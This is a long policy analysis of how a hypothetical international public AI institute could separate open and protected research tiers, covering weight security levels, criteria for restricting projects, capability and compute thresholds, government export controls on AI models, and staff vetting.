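The laboratories already have classified networks, guards and cleared staff to build on, but a new public institute has none of these. Sharing between the environments is also difficult. Open data can move into the classified environment fairly easily, but anything coming out needs review, and AI makes the review harder. A model trained partly on classified data may reproduce some of it, so the laboratory has to treat the whole model as classified, even if most of its training data was public. Running three environments can therefore produce three versions of a model, with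 the most capable version available to the fewest scientists.

The Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, is a working example of a private company's models in a classified environment. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its reasoning models on the machine. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, where it serves researchers from the country's three weapons laboratories. OpenAI said that its employees with security clearances would advise on safety.

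This arrangement lets scientists ask the model secret questions without sending them to a company's servers, and it keeps the company's weights on a machine that few people can reach. But OpenAI supplies a finished model, and the laboratories have no need to share it with the public, whereas a public institute has to find ways for outsiders to benefit from a model it trained inside. Venado therefore shows that a protected environment can run an advanced model, but shows little about how to connect one to open science. Moving a whole machine behind a boundary also takes it away from other users, as happened with Venado, which had previously served unclassified science.

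### A separate site

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) keeps classified research off its campus. It runs Lincoln Laboratory for the US military on an air force base about 20 kilometres away, with a separate workforce, buildings and networks. On campus, students of any nationality can join a project and publish what they find, without worrying that a colleague nearby works on something secret.

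Distance also protects the university's reputation to some extent. Until the early 1970s MIT ran another defence laboratory, the Instrumentation Laboratory, beside its campus in Cambridge. Students protested in 1969 against the laboratory's work on missile guidance. MIT ended the conflict by giving up control of the laboratory, which became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973. The governments behind an AI institute could do the same with a controversial protected tier, but they would then have two institutes, and the secret one might lose the habits of criticism and publication it had shared with the open one.

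A separate site works well when the open researchers do not need what is kept there. A biologist at MIT, for example, rarely needs Lincoln Laboratory's radar. At an AI institute, the protected model may be what the open researchers most want to study, so moving it 20 kilometres away would make their work worse, and they would still need access to it. Locating the site on an air force base, as Lincoln Laboratory is, would cause another difficulty for an international institute, because the host country's military would control who enters.

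| Layout | People | Buildings | Networks and computers | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open tier (CERN, EFAI) | Together | Shared | Shared with many outside users | The institute has nowhere to keep a dangerous result |
| Two tiers (CERN for AI) | Stricter checks for the upper tier | One staff hub, one to five computing campuses | Different security levels | Outsiders' access to upper-tier models crosses the boundary |
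| Secure track (NAIRR) | Approved projects | Existing facilities | Secure systems within an open programme | Protections for private data may not stop a state |
| Three environments (Genesis Mission) | Vetted users, with clearances for classified work | Existing laboratories | Open, restricted and classified | Models trained on mixed data become hard to share |
| Separate site (MIT and Lincoln Laboratory) | Separate workforces | About 20 km apart | Separate | Open researchers cannot easily study protected work |

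### Whether SL3 to SL4 is enough

Juijn and colleagues expect a multi-billion-euro institute to face attackers at OC3 and OC4, but their immediate priority for the models is only SL3. Until the institute reached SL4, it would be exposed to some of those attackers. They do ask for SL4 measures for staff, including occasional integrity tests and an advanced insider programme. Those measures could catch an employee who takes a bribe but would do little against a state that breaks in through an unknown software flaw.

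Even a fairly good defence can fail against repeated attempts. Suppose an OC4 attack on the SL3 system has a 10% chance of success, and three states each try once a year. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds within three years is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. Nobody knows the real chance of success, and the attempts would not be fully independent, but RAND thinks leading states can run far more than three operations a year.

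A new institute could still reasonably start at SL3. It cannot put every SL4 measure in place on its first day, and its early models may be no better than ones a state can download. It should have SL3 in place before its first sensitive model, and reach SL4 before it trains a model that states would make a serious effort to steal. "SL3 to SL4" is too vague because the two levels call for very different buildings and hardware, and an auditor needs to know which applies and from what date.

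If a leading state makes stealing a model a top priority, even SL4 is not enough, and SL5 is probably still years away. Juijn and colleagues hope that their institute will strengthen Europe's strategic autonomy, but the better it succeeds, the more likely it is to attract such an effort. Changing the number of tiers will not prevent the theft. Until SL5 exists, the institute would have to postpone or forgo training any model whose theft it could not tolerate.

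The proposal allows raising the upper tier to SL5 later or adding a third, more secure tier. Adding a third tier seems better, because SL5's restrictions would hamper most upper-tier work, which doesn't need them. The third tier could be small and hold only the models that attract OC5 attackers.

The founders would have to plan for the single-building enclaves of the SL5 draft when choosing where to put the chips. Juijn and colleagues want high-speed connections between campuses, but training a model across several campuses would be hard to reconcile with those enclaves. One campus might be enough, since Juijn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that 40,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 "superchips" on a single campus could train systems comparable to those the leading companies were then developing. That comparison is now two years old, and a campus usually has more than one building, so the founders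 would have to check how large a model they need to train and whether the chips for it would fit in one building.

The upper tier may also be smaller than the founders expect. Juijn and colleagues suggest that if open-weight models keep up with the best private ones, the institute should build on them and train fewer large models from scratch. The institute would then have fewer weights to guard, though it might still hold findings that are dangerous to publish.

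### Whether a middle tier helps

Some work, such as handling private training data, needs tighter access control than an SL2 office provides but doesn't need the shielded building of an SL4 computing hall. With only those two tiers, a director has to protect this work too little or restrict it too much. A middle tier at SL3 would avoid both errors if the right projects were assigned to it.

The middle tier might instead draw in projects that would otherwise have been open. A director who puts a harmless project in the most secure building has to explain the expense and inconvenience. Putting it in the middle tier looks prudent and costs less, so few people will object. Researchers may even ask for it, perhaps to keep competitors from seeing unfinished work.

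If the middle tier slows a project by one month a year and the protected tier slows it by three, each project that moves down from the protected tier saves two months a year, and each that moves up from the open tier loses one. The middle tier therefore speeds up research only if it attracts fewer than two open projects for every project it takes from the protected tier. This calculation leaves out changes in security, but those matter little for projects that were harmless in the open tier.

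American experience suggests that middle categories tend to grow. By 2009, federal agencies were using more than 100 markings for information that was sensitive but not classified. In 2010, President Obama replaced them with a single system called "controlled unclassified information", which now has more than 100 categories. This shows how easily a tier meant for exceptions can come to hold many kinds of material, though it does not prove that officials restrict too much, because many of the categories come from laws on privacy or trade secrets.

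The US government has also tried to do without a middle tier for basic research. A 1985 directive from President Reagan says that federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that it should be controlled through classification when national security requires it. In 2004, however, two American university associations reported more than 100 cases in which research awards came with restrictions on publication or on foreign researchers. Officials had in effect created a middle tier through contracts, with less consistent rules than a formal tier would have had.

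An institute with no middle tier has to watch for unofficial ones, which can arise when a team marks all its documents "internal". But it can often protect a single asset without moving the whole project out of the open tier. Private training data can stay in a secure environment while the researchers using it publish their methods and work in the open tier. RAND likewise sets separate levels for weights and algorithmic insights. A middle tier makes more sense for a large institute with many similar cases, especially where the law already specifies the protections, as it does for health records.

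### A layout for the invented institute

The hypothetical institute, with 500 researchers and a single computing site, chooses two tiers because it has too few intermediate cases to justify a third set of staff, networks and rules. Its protected tier has two compartments, one for model weights and another for work on software flaws and attack tests. These two kinds of asset need different physical protection, however the institute decides which projects enter each compartment.

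The weights have to stay close to thousands of chips, behind a cap on outgoing data. A cap doesn't protect the flaw descriptions, but the cyber team needs only a few rooms and ordinary computers. If both teams shared a network, a thief who got in through the cyber programme's testing tools could reach the weights. The institute therefore gives each compartment its own network, storage and entrance.

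Both compartments go into a separate building at the existing site. The open tier keeps its own building, with an internet connection and SL2 protection for its accounts and unpublished work. Before using an open-weight model, researchers in the open tier compute a short digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with the one the developer published. This detects tampering in transit or in storage, but not a backdoor in the developer's original.

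Staff from different teams can mix more freely than their data can. The institute wants to publish most of its training methods, so it would gain little by forbidding the model's developers to have lunch with the interpretability team. The developers can talk about methods but cannot take weights out of their building. The cyber staff need stricter separation, because a casual remark about an unpatched flaw could be enough for someone to exploit it.

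The founders also decide not to share computers between the tiers, which wastes some capacity. If the protected tier gets 40% of the chips and keeps them busy 70% of the time, its idle chips amount to 12% of the institute's total, which the open tier could have used on a shared system. The institute can reduce this loss by moving whole racks between tiers a few times a year. When a rack returns to the open tier, staff keep its storage drives in the protected tier, reinstall its software and check the low-level code in its chips.

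The protected building opens at SL3 before the institute begins training any model that might need it, because moving a model there later would not remove copies already made in the open tier. The architects leave space for the inspections, guards and extra hardware that SL4 requires, and design one computing hall so that the institute could later convert it to an SL5 enclave. The site is outside the host country's military bases and its guards answer to the institute. This avoids giving one member formal control over who enters, though it does not stop the host's intelligence service.

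Finally, the twelve governments write the layout into the founding treaty in general terms. They adopt CERN's exclusion of military work and its duty to publish, but add an exception that lets the institute withhold protected material. Without the exception, a researcher or member state could argue that the protected tier violates the treaty. The treaty does not specify security levels, because twelve parliaments would be too slow to revise them as attackers improve.

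## Deciding which projects and models belong in the protected tier

Almost any AI research could help an attacker in some way, so protecting everything with a conceivable harmful use would leave little in the open tier. American officials faced the same problem with engineering research during the Cold War, and biologists face it when they plan experiments on pathogens. An AI institute can borrow parts of the rules both groups developed.

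### The Corson criteria

In the early 1980s the US government feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to strengthen its military. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied whether universities should share less. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication.

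The panel wanted most university research to stay free of all restrictions. It accepted that some work needed classification, the legal form of government secrecy, and it left a small "gray area" in between. Research could fall into the gray area only if it met four criteria at once:

- The field is moving fast, and basic science soon turns into applications.
- The technology has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and concerns methods of production.
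- Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other friendly source guards the information equally well.

The restrictions in the gray area were also mild. The government could keep citizens of certain countries out of a project, and it could ask to receive a manuscript when the publisher did. It then had 60 days to request changes, but the university kept the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to count the restrictions it imposed, to show whether the gray area was growing.

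An institute can apply the criteria today by replacing the Soviet Union with the attackers it wants to stop. Most AI research meets the first two criteria, because new methods reach products within months and a training method is a method of production, so most decisions depend on the last two. A model no stronger than the best open-weight model fails the fourth, since an attacker can download an equivalent. A browser flaw that only the institute knows about meets all four.

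The fourth criterion is harder to apply to algorithmic insights. Companies keep their training methods secret, so an institute often can't tell whether others have already discovered the same idea. If a company with poor security already has it, restricting it at the institute achieves little.

The panel's remedies suit AI less well than its criteria do. A 60-day review makes sense for a manuscript but does not protect a file of weights, and an institute with twelve member countries can hardly exclude staff by nationality without losing members. The panel was right, however, to worry more about the know-how visitors gain from working on a project for a long time than about published papers, and that concern also applies to people who train large models.

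### Unrestricted or classified

Under President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, an agency that funds fundamental research must either leave the results unrestricted or classify them, with no category in between. The agency must consider classification before it awards the money and review its grants periodically afterwards.

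An institute would do well to decide whether a project belongs in the protected tier before work begins. Researchers then know from the start whether they will be able to publish, and officials cannot easily add restrictions just because a result turns out to be interesting.

The directive gives little guidance on model weights. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and contrasts it with industrial development and production. Training a trillion-parameter model has features of both. An international institute also has no power to classify anything. It would have to ask a member government to do so, and then follow that government's rules on who may see the material.

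NSDD-189 also makes an exception for restrictions that other laws impose. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, warned that a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum could let officials regain control. Congress later moved all satellites, including research satellites, out of the Commerce Department's export rules, as the university association COGR describes.

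Officials looked for further controls after the attacks of September 2001, and in March 2002 the Defense Department drafted a regulation that would have extended controls on information to basic and applied research, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The department changed course in a 2008 memorandum, *Contracted Fundamental Research*, which cites NSDD-189. The Association of American Universities welcomed the memorandum in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

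The 2010 system of controlled unclassified information then created a formal third option. NSDD-189 remains in force, but an agency that wants a restriction no longer has to justify classification. It can often cite a privacy, export or procurement law that requires a milder control.

A mild control can have large legal effects. NSDD-189 is supposed to keep fundamental research outside "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as sending it abroad. But Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) warns researchers that a project can lose this protection if it accepts limits on publication or on the nationality of its staff. So a single contract clause could require a laboratory to seek licences for its foreign students. Restricting only a specific asset, such as a weights file, reduces this risk.

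### How biologists choose a containment level

Biologists consider both the agent they are handling and what they plan to do with it, starting with the agent's risk group. Group 1 agents do not make healthy adults ill. Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and usually treatable. Group 3 agents can kill, though treatments may exist. Group 4 agents can also kill, and there is usually no treatment.

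Next, they look at the procedure. Growing large volumes of a virus, infecting animals or creating a fine spray makes an accident more likely or more harmful. They then choose a biosafety level, from BSL-1, which resembles an ordinary teaching laboratory, to BSL-4, where staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The level often has the same number as the risk group, but not always. During the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories tested patients' swabs at BSL-2 but grew the live virus at BSL-3.

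An AI institute can choose a project's tier by considering the model's abilities together with the planned work. Suppose researchers download an open-weight model that writes mediocre attack code. Studying how it represents grammar needs no protection. Training it on unpublished software flaws from the cyber-defence programme might produce something much more dangerous, so that experiment belongs in the protected tier even though the original model is public. The new version also needs its own assessment. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through further training, and standard tests often missed the change.

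The comparison with biosafety levels has limits. Risk groups for most pathogens are based on decades of experience with human infections, but a new model has no such record. Biosafety levels also exist mainly to prevent accidents, and measures that contain a virus will not necessarily keep out spies.

Another set of American rules sorts experiments by their likely results. A White House policy of May 2024 covered work on listed agents and toxins if researchers could reasonably expect the work to have one of nine effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. It required stricter review for making a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The lead researcher assessed the project first, a committee at the institution checked the assessment, and the funding agency reviewed the riskier cases.

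In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy, and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they did. His order also defines the research by what it might produce, such as a more harmful or more transmissible pathogen. This definition covers dangerous experiments on agents that aren't on any list. However, it requires researchers to predict the result of an experiment when they are running it to find out the result, and AI developers have the same difficulty.

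In 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed sorting biological data into five "biosecurity data levels" before a model trains on it. Most data would stay at the lowest level, without restrictions. The upper levels would cover data that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads among people.

Classifying models by data level suits an AI institute because the training data exist before training starts, so nobody has to guess what the finished model will do. But this approach cannot retrieve data that are already public, and a model may combine several harmless sources into a dangerous ability. A high data level is a good reason to put a biological model in the protected tier at the start, but a low level does not show that the model is safe.

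### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Several AI companies decide in advance which model abilities would require stronger safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for such an ability, a developer can ask novices to attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates.

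These trials measure the right thing, but the results can be hard to interpret. Suppose ten of 50 novices succeed without the model, and 20 of another 50 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate from 20% to 40%. With groups this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. If the institute had set its threshold at 15 points, the trial would not show whether the model exceeds it.

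Someone must also make the final judgement about whether a model meets a threshold, and companies make it about their own products. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, the third level of its safety scale. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision but thought the process behind it was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for the next major model. A public institute has less commercial reason to judge its own model leniently, though its director may still want a high-profile release.

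Some governments define dangerous models by comparison with others. The framework that followed President Trump's June 2026 executive order covers models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, according to the Center for American Progress. This kind of definition doesn't need revising as models improve, but it can cover the best model of a weak generation and miss a dangerous model that ranks below the leaders. An institute should use fixed standards of ability to decide which models are dangerous, and comparisons with other models to decide whether protection would still achieve anything.

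### How well training compute predicts danger

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Regulators favor it because developers can calculate it before training. A common estimate is *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.

The hypothetical institute plans to train its trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If the model uses every weight for every token, training takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold in several laws and proposals. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If the institute's model used one weight in twenty, training would take 4.5 × 10^24 operations, but the file would be the same size and might be nearly as useful to a thief.

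Anthropic has given regulators a stronger reason to doubt the 10^26 threshold. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. EFAI's planned allowance of computing time, about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year, is more than Anthropic used to train each of those models.

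Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

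Anthropic did not say that all its models were below the compute threshold. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, another user points out that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. A compute threshold could therefore still identify the strongest models. The disclosed figure includes the later stages of training, so it is harder to dismiss as selective counting.

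Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations helps for a while. If training methods became three times more efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and would fall below the new threshold in the third year. A compute threshold also misses changes to existing models that take little compute. A team that trains an open-weight model on attack code may add most of the danger while using a thousandth of the original compute.

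For these reasons, an institute should not use compute to decide that a model is safe. Compute works better as an easy first check for deciding when to begin a run in the protected tier and schedule tests.

### Lists of sensitive subjects

The simplest way to assign projects to the protected tier is by subject matter, a rule that a new employee can apply on the first day. Juijn and colleagues use it for part of their CERN for AI proposal, which puts defensive cybersecurity and intelligence work in the upper tier regardless of what the model can do.

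Lists of protected technologies tend to grow. In 1982 the US government's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages and included everything from particular machines to whole types of technology. Part of it was secret, so some exporters could not check whether it covered them. The Corson panel judged it useless for controlling scientific communication and recommended cutting it drastically.

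An institute also can't tell much about an individual project from its subject heading. A cybersecurity team might be writing a better password guide, while a mathematician with no interest in security might find a way to break an encryption method. The institute could keep its list of subjects to one page and use it only to decide which projects to review more closely.

| Trigger | When the institute knows | What it misses | What it restricts needlessly |
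|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Before the project starts | Dangerous results in harmless fields | Harmless work in sensitive fields |
| Training data | Before training | Abilities learned from ordinary data | Weak models trained on sensitive data |
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models and cheap changes to existing ones | Large models with few dangerous abilities |
| Tested abilities | During and after training | Abilities the testers fail to bring out | Models no more dangerous than free ones |

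### When nobody knows what the model can do

The developers of a large model do not know exactly what they are making until they have trained it, whereas a biologist usually knows which virus is in the freezer. The tests that could show which tier the model belongs in cannot be run until there is a model to test. Developers can start the project in the protected tier and move the model out if the tests go well, or start in the open tier and move it in if they go badly.

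Starting a project in the open tier is cheaper and lets researchers experiment freely, but moving it to the protected tier later requires staff to move or delete every copy of the model. Large training runs create many copies because developers regularly save the unfinished model in case a machine fails. Suppose 20 copies have reached office computers and partner universities, and staff have a 98% chance of deleting each one completely. The chance that they delete all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The institute would also have to assume that nobody had stolen a copy while it was poorly guarded.

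If the institute starts models in the protected tier, most will spend time there unnecessarily, but the only loss is a delay. Suppose one large model in ten turns out to be dangerous and the tests take two months. By the earlier rule for weighing the two errors, starting in the protected tier is better if the harm from one leaked dangerous model is more than nine times the harm from a two-month delay. That seems very likely for a model near the frontier. It is much less likely for small experimental models, and an institute may train hundreds of those a year. It is therefore sensible to start models above a trigger in the protected tier and the rest in the open tier.

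Developers can get some indication of a model's strength before training ends by tracking its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss falls as the model improves, and Kaplan describes it as useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The hypothetical institute could train small versions first, use them to predict the large model's loss, and investigate if the actual loss is lower than predicted.

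However, loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for solving problems such as writing working code. A model might look ordinary after pretraining and then become good at hacking. Staff therefore need to test abilities directly at several points, for example after using an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned compute, and again after reinforcement learning.

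The tests should imitate what a thief could do, such as removing the model's refusals, giving it hacking tools and letting it try a task a thousand times. Testing only the finished chatbot with ordinary requests shows how well its safeguards work, not what someone could do with the weights. Even good testers can miss an ability, so it makes sense to set the threshold for protection somewhat below the level the institute considers dangerous.

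### When a government decides

A government can restrict a model whatever tier the institute has assigned it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week.

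Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the company's objection that the government had not specified its security concerns. The dispute concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. A former White House official said the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, while Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

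Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Mythos was the only model Anthropic itself had tightly limited access to, because of cybersecurity fears, according to ABC News. The order in effect put Fable in a protected tier as well, for about two and a half weeks.

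The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials often send such letters to chipmakers and do not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they had never used one this broadly. An institute can therefore face a restriction without any public rule its lawyers could have read beforehand.

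The order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who queries a model never receives the technology itself, because the weights, design and source code stay on the company's servers. The US government has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules do not cover. The Commerce Department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but under the rules, the mere possibility of extracting a technology does not count as handing it over.

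The law is clearer about weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers them the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. He points out that controlling them would hardly affect a company's ordinary users but would affect foreign employees who work with the files, perhaps including those best able to fix a security problem.

A similar order would affect an international institute far more than this one affected Anthropic. If the invented institute's 500 researchers came equally from twelve countries, about 42 would be citizens of the host, and the order could shut out the other 458, apart from any with permanent residence. The founding treaty should therefore let staff from all member countries work with the weights without separate export licences. It could also require the host to consult the other members before imposing a new control.

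US export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so publishing a model's weights may free them from the rules, while keeping them in a protected tier leaves them subject to control. Avoiding paperwork does not justify releasing a dangerous model, but the exemption could influence decisions about models near the threshold for protection.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 would similarly exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft covers 23 AI technologies in two groups. Developers could not export technologies in the prohibited group, which includes models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and would need a licence to export those in the restricted group.

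According to 荣 (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model would enter the restricted group if its developers used at least 10^26 operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's ten best. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. It would still be exempt because its weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than two trillion parameters and would not be exempt, because it is closed.

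The draft also distinguishes between the model and its use. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but companies would need permission to install restricted technology on servers abroad (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). This approach is close to the legal position the Harvard essay defends and the opposite of what Commerce did in June.

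Releasing new work may still involve the government. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day China published the draft. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global*. The exemption for published work therefore protects what has already been released, but doesn't necessarily give a developer the right to publish its next model.

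The invented institute's model, with one trillion parameters and 9 × 10^25 operations, would fall below the first two Chinese thresholds. Its status under the draft would depend on whether it ranked in the top ten, which could change whenever a competitor released a model. An institute subject to a rule like this would need to know which ranking counts and on what date.

### Sorting the three programmes

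The invented institute assigns tiers to individual assets and experiments, not to whole programmes. A researcher who proposes a project fills in one page about its subject, data, compute and planned procedures. If nothing on the page matches a trigger, the project starts in the open tier the same day.

The interpretability programme goes in the open tier because its models are free to download and most of its findings would give an attacker no significant near-term benefit. The team must ask for a review before it deliberately trains a model to be more dangerous. It must also report any new way to remove safeguards from many models at once that takes few resources. Such a finding could meet all four of the adapted Corson criteria, while an improvement on a well-known method would probably fail the fourth.

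The general model starts in the protected tier because its planned compute of 9 × 10^25 operations is above the institute's trigger of 10^25. The founders set the trigger low because a false alarm causes only a few months of delay. The version that uses one weight in twenty would fall below this trigger, so they add a second one for any model whose small test versions suggest abilities close to those of the best open-weight models. The institute has to protect only the weights, the saved copies, and any training method that meets the Corson criteria.

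The cyber-defence programme puts descriptions of unrepaired flaws, programs that exploit them, and the test set straight into the protected tier. Research on writing safer code stays open. Tools that only repair software also stay open, as long as a repair does not reveal a flaw that users still have.

A panel of five decides the cases that set off a trigger. Its members are the head of security, a model tester, two scientists from other programmes and one person from outside the institute. The director is not a member, because directors have an incentive to withhold too much. If 120 projects start each year and 15% need a decision, the panel will hear 18 cases a year, or about one every three weeks.

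The panel has ten working days to decide whether a project belongs in the protected tier. To place it there, the panel must state which asset is dangerous, who could misuse it and why they could not easily get the same thing elsewhere. Models above the compute trigger start in the protected tier without this justification, because nobody can answer those questions until the tests are done. If the panel misses its deadline, these models stay in the protected tier and ordinary projects start in the open tier.

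Any researcher can protect a finding immediately without asking the panel, because someone who discovers a serious flaw on a Friday evening should not have to wait for a meeting. The protection lapses after 14 days unless the panel has confirmed it.

A researcher who disagrees with the panel can appeal within 30 days to three people who took no part in the decision, two of them from outside the institute. The material stays protected during the appeal, because releasing it early would make the appeal pointless. The researcher might show that the information is already public, or offer to change the procedure, for example by using a weaker model. The three have another 30 days to decide, and must give their reasons in writing.

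Colleagues can also appeal if they think a project is too open, since otherwise appeals could only loosen the rules. Each year the institute publishes the number of projects the panel restricted, the criteria it used and the results of appeals, as the Corson panel wanted the US government to do. If the panel protects 3 of its 18 cases in the first year and 15 in the third, the members can ask whether the research has become more dangerous or the panel more timid.

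## Deciding who may work in the protected tier

Once a project is in the protected tier, the institute has to decide who gets a key to the building and an account on its machines. A background check helps it judge whether to trust a person. Governments also issue clearances, formal decisions that someone may handle secrets up to a certain grade. Trust alone doesn't justify access to a particular file, so security staff also apply the "need to know" principle, which gives people access only to what their current work requires.

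Limiting access by need to know probably improves security more than vetting does, because someone who cannot open the weights file cannot leak it, even if the background check missed something. It also costs less, although scientists who are used to reading whatever interests them may resent it.

### What a shorter access list achieves

Nobody has measured how likely a person with access to a model's weights is to leak them, but suppose the chance is 0.1% a year for each person. If *n* people have access and act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

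| People with access | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 33% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 11% |

Colleagues' chances of leaking are correlated. A round of dismissals can embitter a whole team at once, and a spy who has recruited one researcher may ask for introductions to others. Suppose each person's chance of leaking is 0.55% in one year out of ten and 0.05% in the other nine. The average is still 0.1%, but with 150 people the chance of at least one leak is 56% in the bad year and 7% in each of the others. An institute should therefore review its access list before it announces bad news, as well as on a fixed date.

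A shorter list may also put more pressure on the people who remain, because a spy has fewer targets. If each of the twelve became five times as likely to leak, the yearly chance of a leak would be 5.8%, still less than half the figure for 150 people.

### How the Select Agent Program vets people

The US Federal Select Agent Program oversees 230 laboratories and other organisations that hold listed pathogens and toxins. Nobody may have access to these materials without a security risk assessment, which the program describes in *Security Risk Assessments*. An official at the laboratory submits the applicant's name, and the applicant fills in a form and provides fingerprints. The FBI then searches criminal, immigration, national security and other databases.

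They mainly look for facts that make the applicant a "restricted person" under the law. These include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a supporter of terrorism, unless the applicant is a permanent US resident. The program can also refuse someone whom an intelligence agency reasonably suspects of working for a foreign power.

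The Federal Select Agent Program refuses very few people. In 2024 it reported 8,902 active assessments and 18 denials of access. Approvals last up to three years, so the FBI must complete about 3,000 assessments a year, of which roughly 0.6% end in refusal. This low rate does not show that the check is useless, because people who expect to fail may never apply. But checking for disqualifying facts will not identify someone who has yet to do anything wrong.

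Laboratories must therefore look more broadly at people who want to work with the most dangerous agents. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* recommends assessing the "whole person", including favourable information and the circumstances of any past offence. It suggests asking referees about conflicting allegiances and anything that might make the applicant vulnerable to coercion. For supervisors, the laboratory may also look at complaints and staff turnover. The program suggests annual performance evaluations and periodic criminal record checks after approval. Approved staff must also report worrying behaviour by themselves or their colleagues, but this probably works only if they expect that admitting to debt or illness will lead to help before it leads to dismissal.

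The Federal Select Agent Program's definition of access is useful for an AI institute. According to the program's *FAQ*, a person has access if they can gain possession of an agent, even if they never touch it. A laboratory must therefore vet its cleaners, escort them, add further locks or move the material elsewhere. By the same definition, a system administrator who can reset passwords has access to the weights, even if they never open the file, and belongs on the list of twelve.

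### Nationality at the US national laboratories

The US Department of Energy's laboratories treat applicants differently according to their citizenship. The department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order from 31 March, sets the current rules for foreigners' access to unclassified sites, information and technology. These rules rely on an "indices check", a search of what US government agencies already know about a person.

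| Applicant | Indices check | Longest approval | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a non-sensitive country, working on ordinary subjects in ordinary areas | Not required | Four years | The site decides |
| From most countries on the sensitive list | Before access, or afterwards for outside users of some shared facilities | Two years | The site decides |
| From a "country of risk", such as China or Russia | Before access | Two years | An under secretary or their delegate must approve work on restricted technologies |
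| From a state sponsor of terrorism, such as Iran | Before access | Two years | A top department official must give the first approval, unless the applicant is a permanent US resident |

People with ties to several countries fall under the strictest rule that applies, unless one of their citizenships is American. Researchers from sensitive countries need a waiver to directly supervise contractor employees who hold security clearances. Applicants from any country need an indices check to work on "sensitive subjects", and Berkeley Lab counts information about vulnerabilities in computer systems as one. Information about an AI institute's unrepaired software flaws would fit that description well.

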